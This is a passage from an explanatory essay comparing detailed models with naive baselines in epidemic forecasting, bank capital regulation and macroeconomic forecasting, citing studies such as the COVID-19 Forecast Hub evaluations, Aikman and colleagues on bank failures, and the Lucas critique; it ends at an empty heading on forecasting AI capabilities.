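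In the fourth outbreak, every team failed to predict the turning points. The epidemic kept growing, but errors in the data produced a brief false decline, which most teams' models treated as real. The median error in the timing of the peak was eight weeks, compared with zero in the other three outbreaks. Even the simulation that had generated the outbreaks missed the renewed growth when researchers refitted it to its own distorted data. Its short-term forecasts had an average error of 24%, not much better than the combination's 27%. Most of the remaining error therefore came from the data and the fitting, and a more faithful mechanism would not have removed it.

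### COVID-19 deaths and cases

In the spring of 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) produced one of the most prominent early forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths by fitting a bell-shaped curve, with no underlying mechanism, to the deaths in each state. Such a curve falls as fast as it rises and never rises again, regardless of changes in the virus or public behavior. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) lists the IHME model among those that projected the pandemic would end by May 2020. In most states with a clear first wave, deaths rose steeply and fell slowly, and later waves followed. IHME soon replaced the curve with a model of transmission.

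The CDC and the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from dozens of teams every week. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. Its naive baseline predicted that weekly deaths would stay at the latest reported number, with a range based on past changes. The score penalized forecasts for missing the outcome and for giving unnecessarily wide ranges.

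Eighteen of the 28 models beat the baseline, including the Hub's combination of all the forecasts. The combination had 39% less error than the baseline and was the only model to beat it in every location. It was rarely the best forecast for a given state and week, but it was usually among the better ones. The worst model had about three times the baseline's error.

Fewer models beat the baseline one week ahead (11) than four weeks ahead (19). Adding more kinds of data did not guarantee success. Of the seven best individual models, four used information such as demographics or mobility, and three relied on standard counts of cases, hospitalizations and deaths. The best models included both mechanistic models and models that mostly extended past patterns.

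At turning points, the models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Averaging the models could not remove this shared bias. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the combined forecast's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time.

Case forecasts were worse. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024), only seven of 22 teams beat the "no change" baseline for states, and 11 did so for the whole country. These counts do not support the abstract's claim that most case forecasts beat the baseline. The combined forecast did beat the baseline, but its 95% ranges contained fewer than half of the outcomes as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 because they had repeatedly been unreliable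 during surges.

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow reported cases by several weeks. Most of the people who will die in the next two weeks are already ill, so a death forecast can be accurate even if the model can't predict how many people will catch the virus next month. Case forecasts have no such early signal, so the forecaster has to predict how transmission will change.

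### Behavior as the missing variable

Transmission changes largely because people react to danger. When deaths rise, people stay home and governments impose restrictions, which pushes the reproduction number below 1. When deaths fall, people relax and the number climbs again. Rahmandad and colleagues argue that this feedback keeps pulling the reproduction number toward 1, the value at which the epidemic neither grows nor shrinks. This would explain why "no change" was such a strong baseline. Although it includes no mechanism, it matches the result of this feedback, which most mechanistic models left out.

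A modeler can add the feedback to the basic model by replacing the constant β with a quantity that falls as deaths rise. One version is

β(t) = β₀e^(−ζD(t))

where β₀ is the transmission rate before anyone reacts, D(t) is the number of deaths per day and ζ measures how strongly people respond. With ζ at 0.05, ten deaths a day cut transmission to 61% of its original level, and 50 deaths a day cut it to 8%. With ζ at zero, transmission stays constant, as in the basic model.

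Rahmandad and colleagues tested a similar behavioral feedback on forecasts of American deaths up to 20 weeks ahead, made between May 2020 and March 2021. Their model had only four groups of people and ignored age, hospital care, travel, vaccination and new variants. It included the weather, and before each forecast they reset its estimate of current infections to match recent data. For forecasts more than five weeks ahead, it ranked second against the models in the Forecast Hub. Without the behavioral feedback, the model did worse than most of them. Resetting the infection estimate helped only for about the first eight weeks.

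This is good evidence that behavior was a driving variable, but Rahmandad and colleagues built their model after the events. Although they fitted each forecast only to data available at the time, they already knew that the pandemic had come in waves and that behavior had mattered, a problem they acknowledge. Their test also ended before Delta and Omicron became important.

IHME's later forecasts, made during the pandemic, offer some support. After dropping the bell curve, IHME modeled transmission and assumed that governments would impose restrictions when projected deaths reached 8 per million people per day. Rahmandad and colleagues place this version among the best for long-range forecasts. In *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, an IHME transmission model had the lowest worldwide error 12 weeks ahead, about 24%, among models released in July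 2020. Imperial's projections, also from a mechanistic model, had an error of about 99%. But IHME had changed several things at once, so the improvement cannot be credited to the behavioral assumption alone.

Leaving out behavior also distorts what modelers learn from past data. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted models to first-wave deaths in 19 states and Washington, DC, with and without the behavioral feedback. The models with feedback fitted better in at least 18 of 20 places. They also gave higher estimates of R0 everywhere, by a median of 1.26 in one version, and lower estimates of the share of people who would eventually catch the virus.

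A model with a constant transmission rate β can underestimate R0 and still predict too many infections. It underestimates R0 because a single β has to fit both the fast early spread and the slower spread after people become careful, so the fitted value falls between the two. It overpredicts infections because it can end a wave only by running out of susceptible people, which requires many infections. Pant and colleagues found both errors in artificial data for which they knew the true values.

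Their study tested how well models fitted past deaths, not how well they forecast new ones. They also chose places with a clear rise and fall in deaths, which suits a model of behavioral feedback. The constant model did better in New York, one of the two exceptions.

Few forecasters in the Hub tried to predict changes in behavior. Only seven of the 28 models of deaths and three of the 26 models of cases explicitly assumed that social distancing or similar behavior would change during the forecast period. *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024* found that only half of 105 models included behavior in any form.

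A detailed model can also include a variable that the simple curve leaves out. In a comparison of forecasts for Germany and Poland in early 2021, two teams that simulated individual people anticipated the downturn in Polish cases. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* calls this "a rather rare exception" and attributes it to careful mechanistic modeling and close knowledge of the country. Both teams had drawn heavily on the effects of earlier Polish restrictions, so their models included evidence about the variable that was about to change.

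## Bank capital rules: risk weights against a simple leverage ratio

Regulators use models of bank risk to decide how much capital each bank needs, so banks react to the model as well as to the risk, unlike people in an epidemic, who rarely react to the model of the disease. A detailed model of bank risk therefore has to stay accurate even though the banks it measures can gain by making it less accurate.

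### Capital and the two ratios

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders rather than to depositors and other lenders. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $96 billion of debts has $4 billion of capital. If its assets lose $3 billion in value, the shareholders bear the loss and the bank can still repay everyone else, but a $5 billion loss would leave it $1 billion short.

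The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, or 4% for this bank. It is based on a simple mechanistic model in which losses use up capital and the bank fails when none is left. The ratio measures how large a loss the bank can survive, but not how likely that loss is, so a bank that owns only government bonds can have the same ratio as one that owns only risky mortgages.

The risk-weighted ratio is supposed to correct this by counting safer assets for less:

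risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ sum of (each asset × its risk weight)

Suppose the bank has $40 billion in government bonds weighted at 0%, $40 billion in mortgages weighted at 50% and $20 billion in corporate loans weighted at 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 20 + 20 = $40 billion, so its risk-weighted ratio is 10%. Both ratios rely on the same mechanism and the same capital figure, so comparing them mostly tests whether the weights add useful information.

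### From a few weights to millions of estimates

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank regulators, agreed on the first set of weights in 1988. Its rules, known as Basel I, put assets into four broad categories and set minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets. Corporate loans had a weight of 100% and mortgages 50%, however reliable the borrower. Banks therefore had a reason to keep the riskiest loans in each category, which paid more interest but required no more capital.

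In 2004 the committee replaced these rules with Basel II, which tied capital more closely to risk. Under its standardized approach, a corporate loan had a fixed weight between 20% and 150%, depending on the borrower's credit rating. With a regulator's approval, a bank could instead use its own models. In the basic version of this option, the bank sorts borrowers into grades and estimates the probability p that a borrower in each grade will default within a year. A formula then converts p into a capital requirement. For a one-year corporate loan, it is

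capital per dollar lent = L × [N((G(p) + 3.09√R) ÷ √(1 − R)) − p]

L is the share of the loan the bank loses in a default. R measures how strongly defaults cluster, and the committee's rules set it between 0.12 and 0.24. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The term with N estimates the default rate in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years. If the assumptions hold, a bank with this much capital will survive any year less severe than that.

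The capital requirement is sensitive to p, the default probability. If L is 45%, a $100 loan requires $5.86 of capital when p is 1% and $1.49 when p is 0.1%.

The Basel rulebook grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 347 in 2004 and 616 in 2010, according to *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech by two Bank of England officials (Haldane and Madouros, 2012). They estimated that a large bank might need several million parameters to calculate its capital requirement, compared with a handful of weights under Basel I. A typical credit model used 20 to 30 years of data, and a model of market prices might use less than five.

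### Which ratio identified the banks that failed

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 tested the two ratios. Aikman and colleagues collected data on 116 banks in 25 countries, almost every bank in the world with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 of them had failed. Few formally defaulted, so the count includes banks that needed large government rescues.

For each measure, the researchers looked for the threshold that best separated the failed banks from the survivors. They scored it with a simple formula:

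loss = 0.5 × (false alarm rate − hit rate)

The hit rate is the share of failed banks that the threshold flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of surviving banks that it flags. A perfect measure scores −0.5. Flagging every bank or no bank scores zero, which is a naive baseline.

| Measure at the end of 2006 | Median, failed banks | Median, surviving banks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 3.46% | 4.69% | −0.20 |
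| Wholesale funding | $264 billion | $122 billion | −0.20 |
| Loans divided by deposits | 1.69 | 1.19 | −0.17 |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 7.89% | 8.34% | −0.11 |
| Net stable funding ratio | 0.91 | 0.92 | −0.07 |

Of the banks that failed, 74% had a leverage ratio below 4.15%, compared with 35% of the survivors, a gap of 39 percentage points. The best threshold for the risk-weighted ratio produced a gap of only about 22 points.

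Wholesale funding is money borrowed from financial institutions and markets, and it can disappear quickly in a panic. The net stable funding ratio weights each asset by how hard it is to sell and each source of funding by how long it is likely to stay. This ratio was also a worse predictor than the simpler measure, the total amount of wholesale funding, although that amount partly reflects a bank's size.

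These results have two limits. The researchers chose each threshold using the same banks they scored, so the test was not out-of-sample. The banks also still reported Basel I ratios in 2006, so the comparison shows that ignoring a few crude weights worked better than using them, but it does not directly test the banks' own models.

Haldane and Madouros reported a similar result in 2012 for about 100 large banks. Banks that later failed had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than banks that survived, while risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly. But they drew on preliminary results from the same research project, so the two studies are not independent.

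### UBS and Wachovia

Aikman and colleagues also built a decision tree that applies up to four tests to a bank. The tree flags a bank if its leverage ratio is too low, or if the market value of its shares is too low relative to its risk-weighted assets. It clears any remaining bank that has little wholesale funding. It flags the rest if their loans are more than 1.4 times their deposits.

The Swiss bank UBS, which later needed a government rescue, had a leverage ratio of 1.7% at the end of 2006. The tree flagged it at the first question, even though its market value and deposits looked healthy. A regression would have weighed these strengths against the low leverage ratio and might have given a weaker warning.

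The decision tree failed to flag Wachovia, a large American bank, because its leverage ratio was 5.6%, its market value was high enough, and its loans were only 1.21 times its deposits. The leverage ratio alone would have missed it too. Wachovia's heavy lending to subprime borrowers, people with poor credit, contributed to its downfall. Risk weights should reveal this kind of danger, but Basel I did not distinguish risky mortgages from safe ones.

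Overall, the tree flagged 82% of the failed banks but also half of the survivors. Its loss of −0.16 was slightly worse than that of the leverage ratio alone, although the tree would do better if regulators cared much more about missed failures than false alarms. The researchers also tested trees and regressions out of sample by fitting them to a random 70% of the banks and predicting the rest, repeating this 1,000 times. The two methods did about equally well, and which one did better depended on whether they included wholesale funding.

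### How calm years lower the requirement

Aikman and colleagues used a simulation to study model-based rules. They divided records of corporate bond defaults from 1920 to 2011 into overlapping ten-year blocks and joined random blocks into 100 artificial histories, each 100,000 years long. They gave an imaginary bank a mix of corporate loans like those of four large British banks. For each year, they compared the bank's losses with the capital each set of rules would have required.

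The model-based rule estimated p from the average default rate over the previous five years, the shortest period Basel II allowed. Losses exceeded required capital in about 1% of years, ten times as often as the rule's designers intended. Under Basel I and the standardized approach, losses never exceeded required capital.

Part of the difference arose because the model-based rule required only about two-thirds as much capital, on average, as the standardized approach. But when the researchers scaled the standardized weights to require the same average capital as the model-based rule, the standardized approach still did better.

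The weakness of the model-based rule was timing. After five quiet years, the last crisis drops out of the average, the estimate of p falls, and the bank needs little capital just when it may be about to suffer losses. After a crisis, the estimate jumps and the bank must hold a lot of capital, often when the worst is over. For loans to companies rated B, well below investment grade, the model-based rule required about 50% more capital on average than Basel I, yet losses exceeded capital about 50% more often and the total excess was four times as large.

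The model-based rule did better with a longer run of data. With about 20 years, it met its target of one breach in a thousand years, although a longer record may not help after a structural break. In further tests with artificial data, the rule generally did worse as defaults became more concentrated in rare, severe episodes.

The ranking reversed for the riskiest loans, those to companies rated CCC or lower. Losses exceeded capital in 6.4% of years under the model-based rule, 18.7% under the standardized approach and 30% under Basel I. Defaults on these loans are so common that $8 of capital per $100 is often not enough, and the model-based rule required two to three times as much capital as the simpler rules did. Such loans made up about 2% of major British banks' corporate lending, but a bank that specialized in them would have been much safer under the model-based rule.

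Haldane and Madouros found that other detailed models also needed large samples. They tried to predict which of about 8,500 American banks would fail, using five standard indicators of bank health: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. When they fitted the model to random samples of 100 banks, it predicted failures among other banks worse than any single indicator did, and worse than a baseline that assigned every bank the same probability of failure. With samples of 1,000 banks, the model beat the baseline but not a model that used liquidity alone.

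### How banks adjust to the measure

The risk-weighted ratio may have done badly in 2006 because the weights were wrong, especially for mortgages, or because banks had learned to look safe by the official measure. Reliance on recent data cannot explain the failure, because the Basel I weights were fixed and did not fall during the quiet years before the crisis.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. A bank that must meet a risk-weighted ratio can buy assets that are riskier than their official weights suggest. It can then borrow to buy more assets while its reported ratio stays the same. A bank that uses its own models can also choose assumptions that lower the weights.

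There is some direct evidence of this behavior. Mariathasan and Merrouche, cited in Yang's *Predicting bank failures* (2016), found that banks reported lower risk after they adopted their own models. The drop was larger at banks with little capital, which had the most to gain. Yang also found that the risk-weighted ratios of the largest American banks rose after the subprime crisis began in 2007, while their unweighted ratios kept falling.

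If banks adjust to whatever regulators limit, the leverage ratio should predict failure less well where it is already a rule. American regulators had limited leverage since the 1980s, and Aikman and colleagues found that the leverage ratio was a weaker predictor for the American banks in their sample. Of the two ratios, only the risk-weighted one was a significant predictor of failure among the 8,500 American banks that Haldane and Madouros studied.

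Another explanation, from Haldane and Madouros, is that most of these 8,500 banks were small and local, and risk weights may work better for simple loans that are easy to assess. Yang tested this on 417 American bank failures between 2008 and 2012, separating the largest 10% of banks from the rest. The leverage ratio predicted failure better for the larger banks, while the risk-weighted ratio did better for the smaller ones. In both groups, adding the weaker ratio did not improve the model.

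This makes it unlikely that gaming is the whole explanation, since both groups had been subject to a leverage limit for decades. But Yang did not count rescued banks as failures, and hardly any of the 100 largest banks failed. The results for "large" banks therefore mostly concern banks much smaller than UBS or Wachovia.

The length of the forecast also matters. *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure* (Estrella, Park and Peristiani, 2000) covers American bank failures between 1989 and 1993. Over one or two years, the leverage ratio predicted failure about as well as the risk-weighted ratio. Of the banks that failed within a year, 67% had a leverage ratio below 2%, compared with fewer than 1% of surviving banks. Over longer periods, the risk-weighted ratio was better. For predictions of failures through 1993 based on ratios from early 1988, a measure of fit similar to R² was 0.047 for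 the risk-weighted ratio and 0.032 for the leverage ratio.

Estrella and colleagues suggest that differences in risk take time to show. Even a loan that will probably default within three years is unlikely to default next month. A bank close to failure has also taken many of its losses already, and these reduce its capital directly, so risk weights add less to the prediction.

Their result also fits the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. Banks did not yet report risk-weighted ratios in early 1988, so the researchers reconstructed them from other data. Regulators had not yet begun to require these ratios, so banks could hardly have been managing them. By contrast, banks had faced formal capital requirements without these risk weights since 1981.

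### Using both ratios and adding floors

A bank can raise its risk-weighted ratio by buying assets with low official weights, and it can earn more under a leverage limit by buying riskier assets. Applying both limits makes each tactic less useful. In *The more the merrier*, Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) tested combinations of the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and the net stable funding ratio on pre-crisis data from large banks. Their combined rule flagged a bank if it fell below the threshold on any of the three.

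The leverage ratio alone worked as well as the combination when the goal was to catch no more than about 80% of the failures among the 76 banks. Above that level, the combination produced fewer false alarms and allowed looser thresholds. Buckmann and colleagues calculated that catching 85% of failures would take a leverage threshold of 5% if regulators used that ratio alone, but 4.15% in the combination. The threshold for the risk-weighted ratio would fall from 9.04% to 5.52%.

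Buckmann and colleagues also compared regions. The risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor in North America, where regulators limited leverage before the crisis, while the leverage ratio was better elsewhere. A rule that used both ratios predicted better than either alone. They note that regional differences in risk could also explain the reversal. Their banks must overlap heavily with the 116 in the earlier study, and the two papers share an author, so this is not an independent test of the leverage ratio.

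Regulators can also combine simple and detailed rules by setting a floor under a model's output. Basel II already did this by treating every loan as having at least a 0.03% chance of default. Aikman and colleagues nearly eliminated this floor in their main simulation, so the tenfold breach rate exaggerates the weakness of the rule that banks actually used. With the floor restored, the rule did much better on loans rated BB or above.

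A stronger floor kept the estimated default probability from ever falling below half its long-run average. For loans rated from AA to B, losses no longer exceeded capital, and the bank generally needed less capital than under the standardized approach. For the riskiest loans, losses exceeded capital about a third less often. This was the best result in the simulation for most loans. The model could still distinguish good borrowers from bad ones, and the floor ensured that its estimates still reflected past crises after a few quiet years. Setting the floor requires knowing the long-run average, which a bank with a short record would have to take from someone else's data.

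Some regulators have adopted floors for similar reasons. Sweden introduced a minimum mortgage risk weight of 25% after some banks' models had reduced the weights to as little as 5%.

### The rules in 2026

The 2010 Basel III agreement added an international leverage requirement of 3% but kept the risk-weighted ratio as the main rule. Haldane and Madouros argued that the leverage ratio should be the main rule for the largest banks and that 3% was too low. In their sample, a threshold of about 4% would have best separated failed banks from survivors, and protecting the largest banks from failure would have taken more than 7%.

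*The Stringency and Complexity of Post Crisis Bank Regulation* (Ellis, Giannetti and Jotikasthira, 2026) describes how countries have since moved in different directions. The European Union is introducing an output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its total capital requirement below the standardized one. Britain is adopting the latest Basel rules in a way that leaves total capital roughly unchanged. Switzerland has proposed much higher requirements for UBS, which took over Credit Suisse.

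The United States has loosened its extra leverage requirement for the largest banks. The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) reports that regulators also issued three proposals in March that withdrew a disputed 2023 plan for applying the Basel rules. On September 30, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) finalized changes to its stress test, which estimates banks' losses in a hypothetical recession. The changes are meant to make the test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile.

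Ellis and colleagues also provide the strongest evidence for complicated rules. They used a language model to compare pairs of regulatory changes in 21 countries since 1995 by how strict they were and how hard they were for banks to implement. They then tracked a measure of systemic risk, the danger that many financial institutions get into trouble together. This risk fell by about 22% over two years after changes that were both strict and complex. It also fell after changes that were strict but simple, but that effect disappeared within a year. The researchers suspect that banks found ways around the simple rules.

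They call this evidence preliminary. Many of the strict and complex rules followed the 2008 crisis, when risk may have been falling for other reasons, and comparing with other countries can only partly correct for that. But their finding is compatible with the leverage ratio's success in 2006. Outside North America, few of the banks in that test had faced a leverage limit, so most had little reason to manage the ratio. Once regulators rely on it, banks will have the same incentive to work around it as they had with the risk weights.

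## Large macroeconomic models against naive forecasts

The large models of national economies that central banks began building in the 1960s mostly ignored how banks adjust to new regulations and how workers, shoppers and companies adjust to new economic policies. Economists soon objected that forecasting a variable from its own recent history was often just as accurate. Separately, the American economist Robert Lucas argued that even a model with a good forecasting record could not show what a new policy would do.

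### How the Fed built its model

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began building a model in 1966 with economists at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania. *The Evolution of Macro Models at the Federal Reserve Board* (Brayton, Levin and colleagues, 1997) reports that the version Fed staff began using in 1970 had about 60 behavioral equations. Each one describes how a group such as households or builders responds to income, interest rates and other conditions. Some versions of the Brookings model, which another group of economists had begun a few years earlier, had 200 or more such equations.

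The Fed wanted the project to provide forecasts and a way to trace how its decisions affected the rest of the economy, while its academic partners wanted to settle an argument with Milton Friedman about how strongly the money supply drives output. *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling* (Backhouse and Cherrier, 2019) describes how graduate students spent months on housing, wages or investment and then sent back a block of equations. A block that fitted its own data could still give absurd results once the team joined it to the others. The team considered it a major achievement when the combined model ran eight years ahead without exploding.

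Some of the detail soon became useless. Almost a third of the original equations covered housing and mortgages, because legal limits on deposit interest made mortgages scarce whenever market rates rose. Those limits disappeared around 1980, and Fed staff eventually replaced the whole mortgage sector with a single equation. The model kept growing in other areas and had 124 behavioral equations by 1985.

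Forecasters also adjusted such models by hand. If an equation's recent predictions had been too high, they lowered its constant term before making the next forecast. Backhouse and Cherrier cite a comparison of two leading models in which adjusted forecasts based on guessed inputs were more accurate than unadjusted forecasts based on the true inputs. Business clients paid for these adjustments, so the models' commercial success is weak evidence that the equations were accurate.

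### The contests of 1972

The natural naive baseline for an economic forecast is an autoregression, which predicts a variable from a weighted average of its own past values. Nelson (1972), in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, compared one-quarter-ahead forecasts from the Fed's model with forecasts from simple equations of this kind. The Fed's model was more accurate in the years used to fit it, but the simple equations were more accurate afterward. Diebold (1997), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, calls Nelson's paper a classic, one of several from the early 1970s in which simple extrapolations often matched the large models.

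Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, made a broader comparison of seven econometric models with autoregressions, which forecast a variable from its own past values. He fitted the models to the same data, from 1949 to 1960, and used them to forecast each quarter through 1965. He supplied the true values of any inputs the models did not try to predict, which no real forecaster would have. Of the 33 variables or groups of variables in his summary, the autoregressions gave the best forecasts for 18, and no single econometric model was best for more than seven.

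The autoregressions forecast nearly all prices, interest rates and other financial variables more accurately than the econometric models, and most incomes too. For personal income, their mean squared error was 1.3, compared with 6.8 for the best econometric model and 718 for the worst. The econometric models did better on spending, including business investment and inventories, and one of them gave the best forecast of inflation-adjusted total output.

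Cooper also tested whether the equations had changed between the two periods. Of 18 equations for consumer spending, 14 had. He found no clear link between an equation's stability and its accuracy, so these changes may not explain the poor forecasts.

Stephen Goldfeld, who had built one of the seven models, objected that Cooper had tested only forecasts for the next quarter. An autoregression does well over such a short period because the latest value is usually close to the next one. Goldfeld compared an autoregression's forecasts of inflation-adjusted output with those from the model of the US Commerce Department's Office of Business Economics.

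| Quarters ahead | Autoregression: average error ($ billion) | Commerce Department model: average error ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 2.35 |
| 2 | 6.93 | 3.58 |
| 3 | 9.55 | 4.47 |
| 4 | 11.39 | 4.92 |
| 5 | 13.17 | 5.42 |
| 6 | 14.43 | 5.82 |

These figures are weaker evidence than an out-of-sample test because they cover 1955 to 1966, which must overlap heavily with the years the model's builders used to fit it. But Goldfeld was right that the horizon matters. Between the one-quarter and six-quarter forecasts, the autoregression's error quadrupled, while the model's grew by a factor of about two and a half.

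He and another critic, Michael McCarthy of the Wharton School, also complained that Cooper had refitted the models mechanically. Cooper had switched the spending equations in Goldfeld's model from inflation-adjusted dollars to current ones, and McCarthy saw no sign that Cooper had allowed for the Korean War or new tax laws. The models would probably have done better with their builders' usual care, but it would then have been hard to separate the equations' contribution to the improvement from that of the builders' judgment.

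### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas considered the models' short-term forecasts a success but objected to using the same models to choose between policies. His argument has three premises. The first is that a model's equations summarize decisions, such as how much households spend or how much companies produce. The second is that people make the decisions that suit their circumstances, including what they expect to happen to prices, incomes and taxes. The third is that a change in policy changes what it is sensible to expect. If all three hold, a new policy changes the equations themselves, so a government cannot work out the new policy's effects with equations estimated under the old one.

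The most important example was the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. Many economists concluded that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas showed how the same data could arise even if higher inflation could not permanently lower unemployment.

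In his example, a seller sees the price of her own product rise but doesn't know whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. She guesses that it is some of each and produces more. Across the whole economy, this gives

output = normal output + s × (inflation − expected inflation)

s = b × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Here b measures how strongly sellers respond to a higher relative price, τ² is the variance of relative prices across markets, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expect.

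Suppose s is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years, so people expect 2%. A year of 4% inflation then raises output by 1%, and an economist who plots output against inflation will find a steady relationship. If the government now aims for 6% inflation permanently, the old equation predicts output 2% above normal every year. But once people expect 6%, the gap between actual and expected inflation is zero and the gain disappears. If the new policy also makes prices more erratic, the slope changes too. If σ² starts equal to τ², tripling it halves s, because sellers learn that a higher price is more likely to reflect general inflation.

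More data from the old period would not help. Another thirty years at 2% would reduce the variance of the estimated slope and make the economist more confident in the forecast, but the forecast would still be biased because it applies the old relationship to a new situation.

Such errors can be large. Lucas considered a tax credit for business investment that is usually available for one year and then withdrawn for about five. Companies would rush to invest while it lasted, but the standard method of estimating its effect was to treat every tax change as permanent. Lucas calculated that the credit's immediate effect could be about 4.5 times the standard estimate, though he expected a smaller ratio if companies took longer to adjust.

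High inflation and high unemployment for much of the 1970s seemed to support Lucas. But Brayton and colleagues report that the Fed had already removed the permanent trade-off between the two from its model by 1974, and that the revised wage and price equations changed little over the next 20 years. The critique showed that a policy change could make any equation inaccurate, but evidence was still needed to tell whether a particular equation's errors would be large enough to matter.

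### Exchange rates with the true inputs

A model might forecast badly because its mechanism is wrong or because the forecaster guessed interest rates and output wrongly. Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff separated these possibilities in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983). They tested three models that explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, output, interest rates and similar variables. They gave each model the actual values those inputs later took and compared its forecasts with a forecast of no change.

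The baseline predicted the dollar's exchange rate against the German mark, the British pound and the Japanese yen at least as well as the models did, over periods from one month to a year. For the pound a year ahead, its typical error was about 10%, compared with 14% to 15% for the models. Bad inputs could not explain the models' failure to do better. Either the relationships in the models were wrong or they had not stayed constant long enough to estimate.

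Later researchers found exceptions, but few lasted. Nelson Mark reported in 1995 that economic conditions helped predict exchange rates three or four years ahead, and Lutz Kilian challenged that result in 1999. In 2005, Yin-Wong Cheung, Menzie Chinn and Antonio Garcia Pascual tested newer models. Some predicted the direction of change better than chance, but none consistently had smaller errors than a forecast of no change, and a model that worked for one currency or period often failed for another.

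Interest rates and money may still affect exchange rates despite this failure. Traders buy and sell on what they expect, so today's exchange rate already reflects most of what anyone can foresee, and later changes come mostly from news. Charles Engel and Kenneth West showed in 2005 that, under plausible conditions, a standard theory of exchange rates implies that changes are nearly unpredictable. In such a market, "no change" can be the best forecast even for someone who knows how exchange rates are determined.

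### Models built to answer Lucas

Many economists responded to Lucas by modeling the decisions directly. In a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, households and companies plan ahead, form expectations about policy and respond to random shocks, so a change in policy changes how they behave. The mechanisms in these models are explicit, but the versions central banks use have dozens of parameters.

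In 2007, Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published an influential DSGE model of the American economy and reported that its forecasts could compete with those of vector autoregressions, which predict each variable from the past values of all of them. But a vector autoregression with as many variables as their model is a fairly weak benchmark. With seven variables and two past values of each, it has 7 × (2 × 7 + 1) = 105 coefficients, and estimating that many adds variance to its forecasts. Statistical techniques can reduce this variance, but an autoregression with three variables, or only one, often predicts better.

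In 2010, Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak tested whether the Smets and Wouters model forecasts well in absolute terms. It predicted inflation and growth very poorly in the calm years before the 2008 crisis, and the Fed staff's forecasts and statistical methods did equally badly. They explain that when a central bank reacts to every foreseeable rise in inflation, only the unforeseeable part remains. A naive baseline may therefore do well because the policy works. This resembles the explanation for epidemics, in which people's reactions keep pulling the reproduction number toward 1.

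Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian found in 2001 that three sets of inflation forecasts based on modern versions of the Phillips curve, covering about 15 years, were also no more accurate than assuming that next year's inflation would equal last year's.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

A naive forecast should do worst when inflation moves sharply. In November 2021, when the latest figure for British inflation was 3.1%, the Bank of England expected it to peak at about 5% the following April and then fall back. Inflation reached 9.0% in April 2022 and 11.1% in October. The Bank's forecast for April was about 4 percentage points too low, and a forecast of no change would have been 5.9 points too low.

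The Bank of England's forecast was better than the baseline but still a poor guide for setting interest rates. Its officials could not have foreseen how much Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 would raise energy prices. They also combined judgment with several models, including the DSGE model COMPASS, so the error cannot be attributed to any one model.

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024. He found that its forecasts had become much less accurate, although other forecasters had similar trouble. He considered COMPASS seriously deficient and recommended replacing or thoroughly overhauling it. He also urged the Bank to publish more alternative scenarios to show what it might do if, for example, energy prices rose further.

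### The defense from policy analysis

A central argument for keeping large models is that they can compare policy scenarios. Diebold distinguishes an unconditional forecast, of what will happen if policy stays the same, from a conditional one, of what would happen under a particular policy. An autoregression can often provide an unconditional forecast, but it can't predict what would happen if the central bank raised interest rates by two points instead of one, because that requires a model of how interest rates affect other variables.

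A model that forecasts poorly can still be useful for comparing policies. Suppose it misses a rise in oil prices and predicts inflation three points too low under each of two interest-rate plans. The errors cancel when officials compare the plans, so the estimated difference may still be right. In 1974, Fed economists used their model to estimate the effects of the first oil shock, though they had to add many of the necessary links by hand. Brayton and colleagues judge the result reasonably accurate.

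But Lucas aimed his critique at exactly this use. If people change their behavior differently under the two plans, the errors no longer cancel. The Fed's original model, for instance, gave the same cost of reducing inflation whether or not the public believed the central bank would go through with it. Its 1996 replacement, FRB/US, allows different assumptions about expectations and describes the American economy with 40 behavioral equations. *The FRB/US Model* (Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider, 2014) describes it as one of several models that Fed staff consult.

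Policy comparisons are also much harder to check than forecasts, because a country follows only one policy at a time and nobody sees what would have happened under the other. The contests run by Cooper and by Meese and Rogoff come close to a check. In both, the models received the true inputs, and their equations still often produced the wrong outcomes. A central bank has to choose an interest rate, and an autoregression will not help it choose, so it needs some model of cause and effect, but that model could have six equations instead of 124.

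## Forecasting AI capabilities: expert panels against lines on a graph

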